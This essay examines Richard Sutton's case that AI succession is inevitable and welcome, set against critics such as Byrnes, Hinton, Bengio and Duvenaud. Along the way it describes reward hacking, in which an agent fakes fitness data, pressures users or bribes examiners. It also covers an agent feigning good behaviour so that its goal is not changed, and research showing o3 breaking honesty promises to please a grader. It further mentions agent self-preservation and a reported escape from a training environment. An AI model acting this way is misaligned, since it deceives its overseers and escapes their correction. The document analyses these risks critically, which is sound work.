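The worry about concentrated power is serious. A government that alone decided who could train a large model would be frightening, and it could easily use safety as an excuse. But the measures Sutton groups together differ a lot. Requiring developers to test a product before they sell it doesn't take the global enforcement power that a worldwide pause would. Aviation authorities, for example, certify every type of airliner, and rival companies still build them.

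A bigger gap in Sutton's argument is that it is about who should make decisions, while the people he criticises are mostly asking what a capable agent will do once it is running. Even if he won the political argument completely, and thousands of laboratories built agents with no pauses and no limits on computing, each laboratory would still have to give its agent a goal and could get it wrong.

Sutton's reply is to work on incentives. He said in Singapore that the dangers come from people, so we should change the world around the AIs rather than the AIs themselves. In his view, people who grow up where cooperation isn't rewarded won't cooperate, and he wants AIs to find cooperation natural. This is a reasonable but incomplete answer. Trade and law get selfish people to treat each other decently every day, but only while nobody can do better by taking than by trading.

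Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, gives a historical example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Europeans in the Americas could have traded with the people who lived there, to everyone's benefit, but killing or enslaving them and taking their property was more profitable. Sutton's reef avoids this because nothing in it dominates. But Sutton also expects the most intelligent agents to gain resources and power over time, and it's hard to see how the reef could stay that way if they do.

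Byrnes doesn't think the strong always prey on the weak. Working adults could take everything their frail parents own, but most don't, because they care about their parents. He wants researchers to work out how to build agents that care in this way. He thinks Sutton overlooks this option because Sutton sees only two: building superintelligence as fast as possible, or preventing it forever with a global dictatorship.

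In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that Sutton is willing to predict what future AIs will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and that he could predict what they will want in the same way.

### Who chooses the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent's goals start with its reward. When Patel asked Sutton what the reward function of a general agent would be, he answered that it is "arbitrary". He meant that the theory works with any reward, such as winning for a chess program, nuts for a squirrel, or pleasure and the absence of pain for animals in general. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better. The theory doesn't supply a goal, so the designer or the user has to choose one.

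In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton explained that OaK, his planned agent, invents its own subproblems, but in pursuit of reward (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). The reward therefore matters even more, because people won't have chosen the intermediate steps.

Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but thought people could still teach AIs honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton then allowed that general principles might help, and added that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This was a large concession, because an agent that accepts a refusal has a value that it was given or had to learn, and people can want it to have that value without a complete theory of ethics.

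Sutton has co-written one proposal for the reward. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human raters hold an agent back, because they judge its actions without seeing the consequences. (David Silver, his co-author, is a former student who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo.) They prefer grounded rewards, which come from measurements of the world. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would then choose and combine the relevant signals. A very simple version would be

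r = w₁ · sleep + w₂ · steps − w₃ · resting heart rate

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each signal counts. Two processes then run together:

- The agent learns to act in ways that bring as much r as possible.
- The user reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the weights to raise that satisfaction.

Silver and Sutton think this makes it possible to correct a bad reward. Their example is the well-known thought experiment of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into them. In their scheme, people would show concern, and the system would change the reward long before the Earth's resources ran out.

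The chapter is more cautious than Sutton's speeches. He and Silver accept that learning from experience will increase certain safety risks. Agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and agents that don't think in human ways may be harder to interpret. They also argue that an agent that keeps learning can notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour, and that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow down AI that improves itself. But they admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The chapter dates from April 2025, a month after Sutton had called the concerns overblown.

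### Why a reward is hard to get right

Byrnes wrote his essay as a reply to this chapter. He agrees with its forecast that the most powerful AIs will be reinforcement learning agents, but he objects to the rewards. An agent can earn them in unintended ways, which researchers call specification gaming. If the reward counts steps on a fitness tracker, the agent can strap the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise forever and stop them from switching the agent off. If the reward is the user's Spanish exam result, the agent can bribe the examiner.

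User feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can pressure the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes calls the range of reward functions the system can choose from "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If all of them are dangerous, adjusting the weights only moves the system from one dangerous reward function to another.

Engineers already deal with milder cases. In one boat-racing game, an agent learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the course. The usual remedy is to change the reward and train again. Byrnes accepts that this works today, but he expects it to stop working when agents plan well enough to anticipate the correction. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to prevent people from changing that goal, so it would behave well until they could no longer change it. Silver and Sutton's remedy therefore depends on the agent's cooperation,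 which is in doubt.

The value function poses another difficulty. An agent usually judges a plan by its learned prediction V, not by the reward itself. Temporal-difference learning keeps correcting V, but only after the agent has acted and observed the reward, so V may be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Usually this leads to a single mistake, but if the agent has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its own reward, the correction comes too late.

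Byrnes finds the same gap in people. Many refuse an addictive drug, even though it would feel good, because they don't want to become addicts. They act on their learned values instead of pursuing the reward. This is good for them, but it should worry a programmer who relies on reward to determine what an agent wants.

Byrnes thinks people can take a current language model's apparent kindness more or less at face value, because the model learned its habits from human writing and most humans care about others. An agent that learns from reward alone does not inherit those habits. Sutton wants AI to learn from experience instead of human data, but that data may be what keeps today's models fairly decent.

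Byrnes overstates his case when he says people could be all but certain that such an agent, if it seemed nice, was only pretending. No one has built the agent, and its early attempts at deception might be clumsy enough to catch. But his objection doesn't depend on that certainty. He showed how a capable agent could exploit the reward that Silver and Sutton sketched, and nothing Sutton has said about centralised control fixes that problem.

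### An experiment on pleasing the grader

In April 2025 Byrnes was fairly relaxed about current models. He commented under his essay that the dishonesty of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was a minor training problem that companies would soon correct without new ideas. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give a reason the problem may be harder to correct than he thought.

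During training, an automatic grader scores what the model does. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers trained this information into the models because a model might disbelieve it in a prompt or realise that it was being tested.

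They then gave both copies a task that required breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They did this with an early and a late version of o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
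| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In 14 coding tests, the documents described harmless preferences, such as one style of loop over another. The model also sided with the grader more in these tests as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, training made little difference. Training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more obedient to everyone.

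The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on its tasks for reward. This version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

Sutton could cite the 9% in his favor, since the late model was mostly honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, as his account of incentives would predict. But that honesty lasts only while the model believes a grader is watching and rewarding the right thing. Højmark and colleagues also warn that more training may not remove the habit, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks and leaves training nothing to correct. This is a problem for Silver and Sutton's plan to fix the reward by trial and error.

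The researchers used language models without safety training and planted false beliefs in them, so the percentages don't measure how often a released product lies. The results also don't show a model plotting against anyone. But the worry Sutton calls overblown starts with agents that learn to pursue reward even when this conflicts with what people meant, and in these models that tendency increased with reinforcement learning.

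Sutton told Patel that an AI that absorbs knowledge from its own copies could take in "hidden goals" it never chose, and that these could warp or even destroy it. He expects this to become a big concern. The people who build an AI face much the same problem.

### Hinton, Bengio and Barto

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio openly disagree with Sutton. They won the Turing Award in 2018 and hold the posts at Vector and Mila that correspond to his at Amii. In 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Byrnes notes that Silver, Sutton's co-author, supports it too.

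At the Nobel banquet in December 2024, Hinton said that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. In November 2026 he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke about the alignment problem at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026) called their message a "three-year alarm bell" in *'Sock puppets'*. Judging from what he said at Heidelberg, Sutton would answer Hinton that people never had such control. That is true of any one person, but people together can still switch off every machine they have built so far.

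When Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, he wrote that AI agents were already showing signs of deception and self-preservation. He is now trying to build a capable AI with no goals of its own. If he succeeds, nobody will need to find a safe reward for it. Sutton probably wouldn't call it intelligent, because he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals.

Andrew Barto, Sutton's fellow laureate, has a more practical complaint: companies are releasing AI to millions of people without safeguards. Maruccia reports his comments, made to the Financial Times, in *Reinforcement learning pioneers harshly criticize the "unsafe" state of AI development*. Barto said that good engineers try to limit the harm a technology does, and that he doesn't see AI companies doing so. He said selling access to huge data centres drives the business, and "that is not the motive that I would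 subscribe to". According to Maruccia, both Barto and Sutton compared releasing AI this way to a company testing a bridge by opening it to the public.

Barto wasn't talking about extinction and didn't ask for a pause. But a person can fully share Sutton's distrust of powerful authorities and still want someone to check that AI systems are safe.

### The other Edmonton chairs

In a 2022 keynote, which Amii summarised, Martha White argued for "supportive AI" that works with people and makes them more effective. Ideally, people would make the important high-level decisions, while the AI handled lower-level ones and made sense of complex information. For example, a machine might go through a patient's data and recommend treatments, and the doctor would choose among them based on the patient's circumstances and wishes. White thinks reinforcement learning suits this because it lets an AI adapt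 to the person it works with and complement their skills.

This emphasis differs from Sutton's because the person stays in charge by design. But White was describing a purpose for AI, so her talk isn't evidence of a position on catastrophe or regulation.

Fyshe co-hosts Amii's podcast, *Approximately Correct*, which had Sutton as a guest in October 2024. According to Amii's *Rich Sutton's New Path for AI* (2024), he discussed what holds AI research back and how society could benefit from a fuller understanding of intelligence. His appearance on the show is not evidence that Fyshe agrees or disagrees with his views.

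Bowling and Pilarski wrote the Alberta Plan with Sutton, and Machado and Adam White also work on reinforcement learning. This work does not imply that the four share his politics, and their views on AI catastrophe and regulation are an open question.

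## Sutton's argument that succession by AI is inevitable and welcome

Sutton dismisses fears of AI. He expects a "succession" in which AIs, or people whose minds AI has enhanced, take over resources and power from present-day humans, and he thinks people should be glad about it.

### The four steps

Sutton set out the argument to Patel in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation has a unified view that dominates the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
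2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He said that together these make succession "sort of inevitable", but gave no date. He also left open whether the successors will be AIs or "augmented humans", which makes the conclusion easier to accept than it first sounds. Succession could mean a world run by people's great-grandchildren with brain implants or a world with no people in it.

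Other writers use "successionist" more narrowly. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from the news site Vox that says successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if people then went extinct. Torres objects that many people who don't want AI to succeed humanity still want transformed humans to replace the biological species. Sutton's four steps cover succession by either AI or transformed humans, and they don't require extinction.

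### How the view developed

Sutton has held some version of this view since at least 2022. In a keynote that year, he urged Alberta to aim to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. According to Amii, he compared the importance of doing so to that of the rise of human life on Earth.

In June 2023, Sutton discussed aligning AI with human values at a University of Toronto conference. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He argued that people with different goals mostly live together, so people and AIs could too, without perfect agreement. He suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, though he didn't mean self-driving cars. He thought that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that AIs might eventually assert their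 place as "successors" if people held them down. On 7 July he gave a keynote called "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

The comparison with citizens is attractive, but it's unclear what equal citizenship would mean for an AI that could copy itself a million times. Human citizens are roughly equal in strength, and each has one vote. If an AI can be wronged, Sutton's remark about slaves raises a serious moral problem that people who talk only about control tend to overlook.

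By 2025 Sutton's tone was more triumphant. That June he told an audience in Singapore that AI was "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe", and NUS News reports that he expected superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good". In the abstract of his February 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he again calls AI the universe's inevitable next big step and recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

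### Why he thinks people should be glad

Sutton has several reasons for welcoming succession that are separate from the four steps. He told Patel that people have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that achieving this would be a triumph for science and the humanities.

He also asks people to take the universe's point of view and divides its history into four stages. Dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now gives rise to designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can be copied without anyone understanding them. Parents, for example, make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. Someone who understood a mind could change it in new ways and at a different speed, and AIs could go on to design other AIs.

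Today's AI fits Sutton's account badly. Developers can copy a network's weights perfectly, but they understand only a little of how it works. By Sutton's definition, that makes the network closer to a replicator than to a designed thing. OaK, his planned agent, would solve only part of this problem. Its makers would understand its learning rules, but nobody would have designed the features and subproblems it invents.

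Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. He says he finds this odd, because people hold their view so strongly that it hardly feels like a choice.

His other reasons are about humility. He considers humanity's record far from perfect and the present state of the world "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He warns against the entitled feeling that because people were here first, things should always go their way. Most people don't control the atom bombs or their own governments, he says, and would do better to work on their own lives and families. He calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one way, and says this leads to conflict.

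This warning also applies to AI developers, because building superintelligence pushes everyone toward one future, including people who don't want it.

### Can rivals agree on limits without a world government?

Sutton is right that nobody runs the world, but people can agree on one rule without agreeing on everything else. For example, governments with very different politics agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

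In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI laboratories adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

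Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words (strictly, N tokens, which may be parts of words), one first calculates the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ)

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

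Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, sets out:

- Loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning after its training on text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's overall measure of capability gives them 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
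- Companies could make the number worse without making the model weaker.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI departing from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, similarly conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but weaker than other ways to slow development. They suggest that a developer could cheat by building a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly but could surely still be extremely capable.

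Perplexity would be an even less suitable measure for Sutton's own programme, because an agent that learned entirely from its own experience, with no training on text, might have no meaningful perplexity score. If he is right about where AI is heading, a limit based on perplexity would miss the systems that matter most.

Still, the exchange weakens the first step of his argument. Two fierce competitors, with no world government above them, publicly agree that they need limits and are arguing about how to measure those limits. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and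 will in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

These delays are short, and talk alone doesn't commit anyone to anything. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman named no first limit, no one to check that companies comply and no penalty for breaking the rules. A company that cheated could get ahead, so the lack of a world authority makes a lasting agreement difficult, though not impossible. Sutton might approve of the form of such an agreement, if not its aim, because a voluntary deal between rivals resembles the decentralised cooperation he advocates.

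A limit that rose with human abilities would also allow one kind of succession. People could become far more capable, with or without implants, and AIs could advance alongside them without getting far ahead.

### Does the most intelligent thing end up in charge?

The two middle steps of the argument are the most likely to hold. Researchers have already built systems that play chess and Go far better than humans, and Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI in the same essay in which they ask for limits. Developers may well reach superintelligence before anyone understands how intelligence works, which would not affect Sutton's forecast but would undermine his account of design.

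The claim that intelligence brings power is less certain. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, used to lead an alignment-testing team at Anthropic. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he repeated the common observation that the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann didn't take over the Earth. Duvenaud finds this only somewhat reassuring. He thinks people differ fairly little in intelligence and power, and that strong property rights protect the weaker ones, but a much bigger gap might change that.

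His historical examples fit Sutton's forecast better, though for a different reason. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections, and mostly knew the entrepreneurs who were about to get rich, but most of the new wealth went to people outside the aristocracy. Kings once had absolute power, and many became figureheads.

Neither group lost out because someone more intelligent came along. They lost out because other people had become more useful. If AIs can do all the work that people do, and do it more cheaply, power may move to them or their owners for the same reason. But usefulness leaves people more to work with than raw intelligence does, since laws on tax and ownership affect who keeps the proceeds. (The aristocrats had the law on their side too, so this is no guarantee.)

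At the Toronto conference, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. This is doubtful, because people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, usually by hunting them or taking over their land, without wanting to wipe them out. When Patel brought up future generations, Sutton asked whether he meant something like the Neanderthals giving rise to Homo sapiens. That comparison weakens his case, because the Neanderthals died out.

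### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

In his 2026 abstract, Sutton writes that AI can be viewed as the universe's inevitable next step, "in which case it should be embraced". But even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that we should embrace it, since everyone's death is inevitable too and few people welcome it.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big companies and who saw succession as inevitable but did not welcome it. He thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that AI would end up ruling people permanently, but he said, "It's not my preferred outcome." He was resigned to it because he saw no other option for humanity, though he still thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everybody might die.

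Sutton told Patel that succession could have good outcomes, "less good outcomes" and "bad outcomes". This is hard to reconcile with the "unalloyed good" of his Singapore talk three months earlier. The later remark is more sensible. It also gives people a reason to try to steer succession, because even if some kind is certain, they may be able to influence which kind they get.

Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, but said that handing power to successors isn't safe just because they are related to us, pointing out that the Nazis were human. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over who holds power anyway, and that people who think the world is in a bad state are more open to change. Patel answered that someone in Russia in the early 1900s who thought the tsar was doing badly would still want to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting the Bolshevik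 Revolution. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, then returned to how limited their control is and to his warning about entitlement.

Patel also compared steering AI to raising children. He said parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president and a daughter to run Intel, but they can teach both to behave decently if they ever gain power. Sutton answered that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents. The comparison also prompted him to say that change should be voluntary.

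Change can be both inevitable and voluntary in the sense that each person chooses freely while the overall result is predictable. For example, nobody forced most people to buy a mobile phone, yet it was very likely that nearly everyone would.

But a choice is voluntary only if refusing it is tolerable. If the most intelligent beings gain the resources, anyone who refuses to be enhanced may gradually lose theirs. Protecting these people would require rules and an institution strong enough to enforce them against beings far more capable than any human. Sutton distrusts institutions with that much power, and cooperation alone won't protect people if the stronger beings no longer need anything from them. He therefore needs to explain what would keep succession voluntary.

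### The same forecast, seen as a catastrophe

Duvenaud thinks competition leads to that outcome. He co-wrote a paper on what he calls gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control through ordinary economic and political pressure. He argues that this could happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. He told Wiblin there is a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values.

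At first, life would probably improve. Goods and services would become much cheaper, and people might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling. Eventually a basic resource such as land or energy would become scarce again. Ten or a hundred people might live on an acre that could support millions of simulated minds, and the rest of society could start to see their use of the land as selfish.

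People would also have lost their political protection. Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. Unemployed citizens would have plenty of time to protest but couldn't strike, and governments that restricted their freedom might outcompete those that didn't. Politicians would promise to keep people in charge, then find that they couldn't keep that promise.

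Duvenaud admits that parts of this are speculative. Keeping people alive would be very cheap for such a rich economy, and he has no decisive argument that people couldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever. His 70–80% estimate is also a personal judgement. But he describes how succession could happen without a robot uprising. The decentralisation Sutton emphasises wouldn't prevent this, because competition between many independent companies and governments drives the process.

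The two men expect a similar shift of power, though Duvenaud sees more chance of changing course and wants better forecasting, government and coordination while people still have influence. They disagree mostly about whether losing control would be bad. Sutton takes the universe's point of view and finds no reason for people to stay in charge. Duvenaud thinks people determine what counts as valuable, and he fears that competition will favour "locust-like beings" that want growth for its own sake. Such beings would be a new stage in the universe just as much as wise and generous ones would, so we can't use the four stages to decide which to welcome.

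Duvenaud would rather keep people in control and let them decide. If a future full of AIs is as wonderful as Sutton thinks, people who are flourishing can choose to create it. Wiblin objected that some things might be valuable whatever people believe, and that conscious AIs might have preferences that count too, so a takeover that no human endorsed could still turn out well. Duvenaud called this a "weird corner case", because if people die out, something else has probably gone badly wrong.

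His answer is persuasive on grounds of caution, because people who keep control can hand it over later but may never get it back once they lose it. But if AIs can be wronged, people might spend the years of waiting keeping them in the slavery that Sutton condemned in Toronto.
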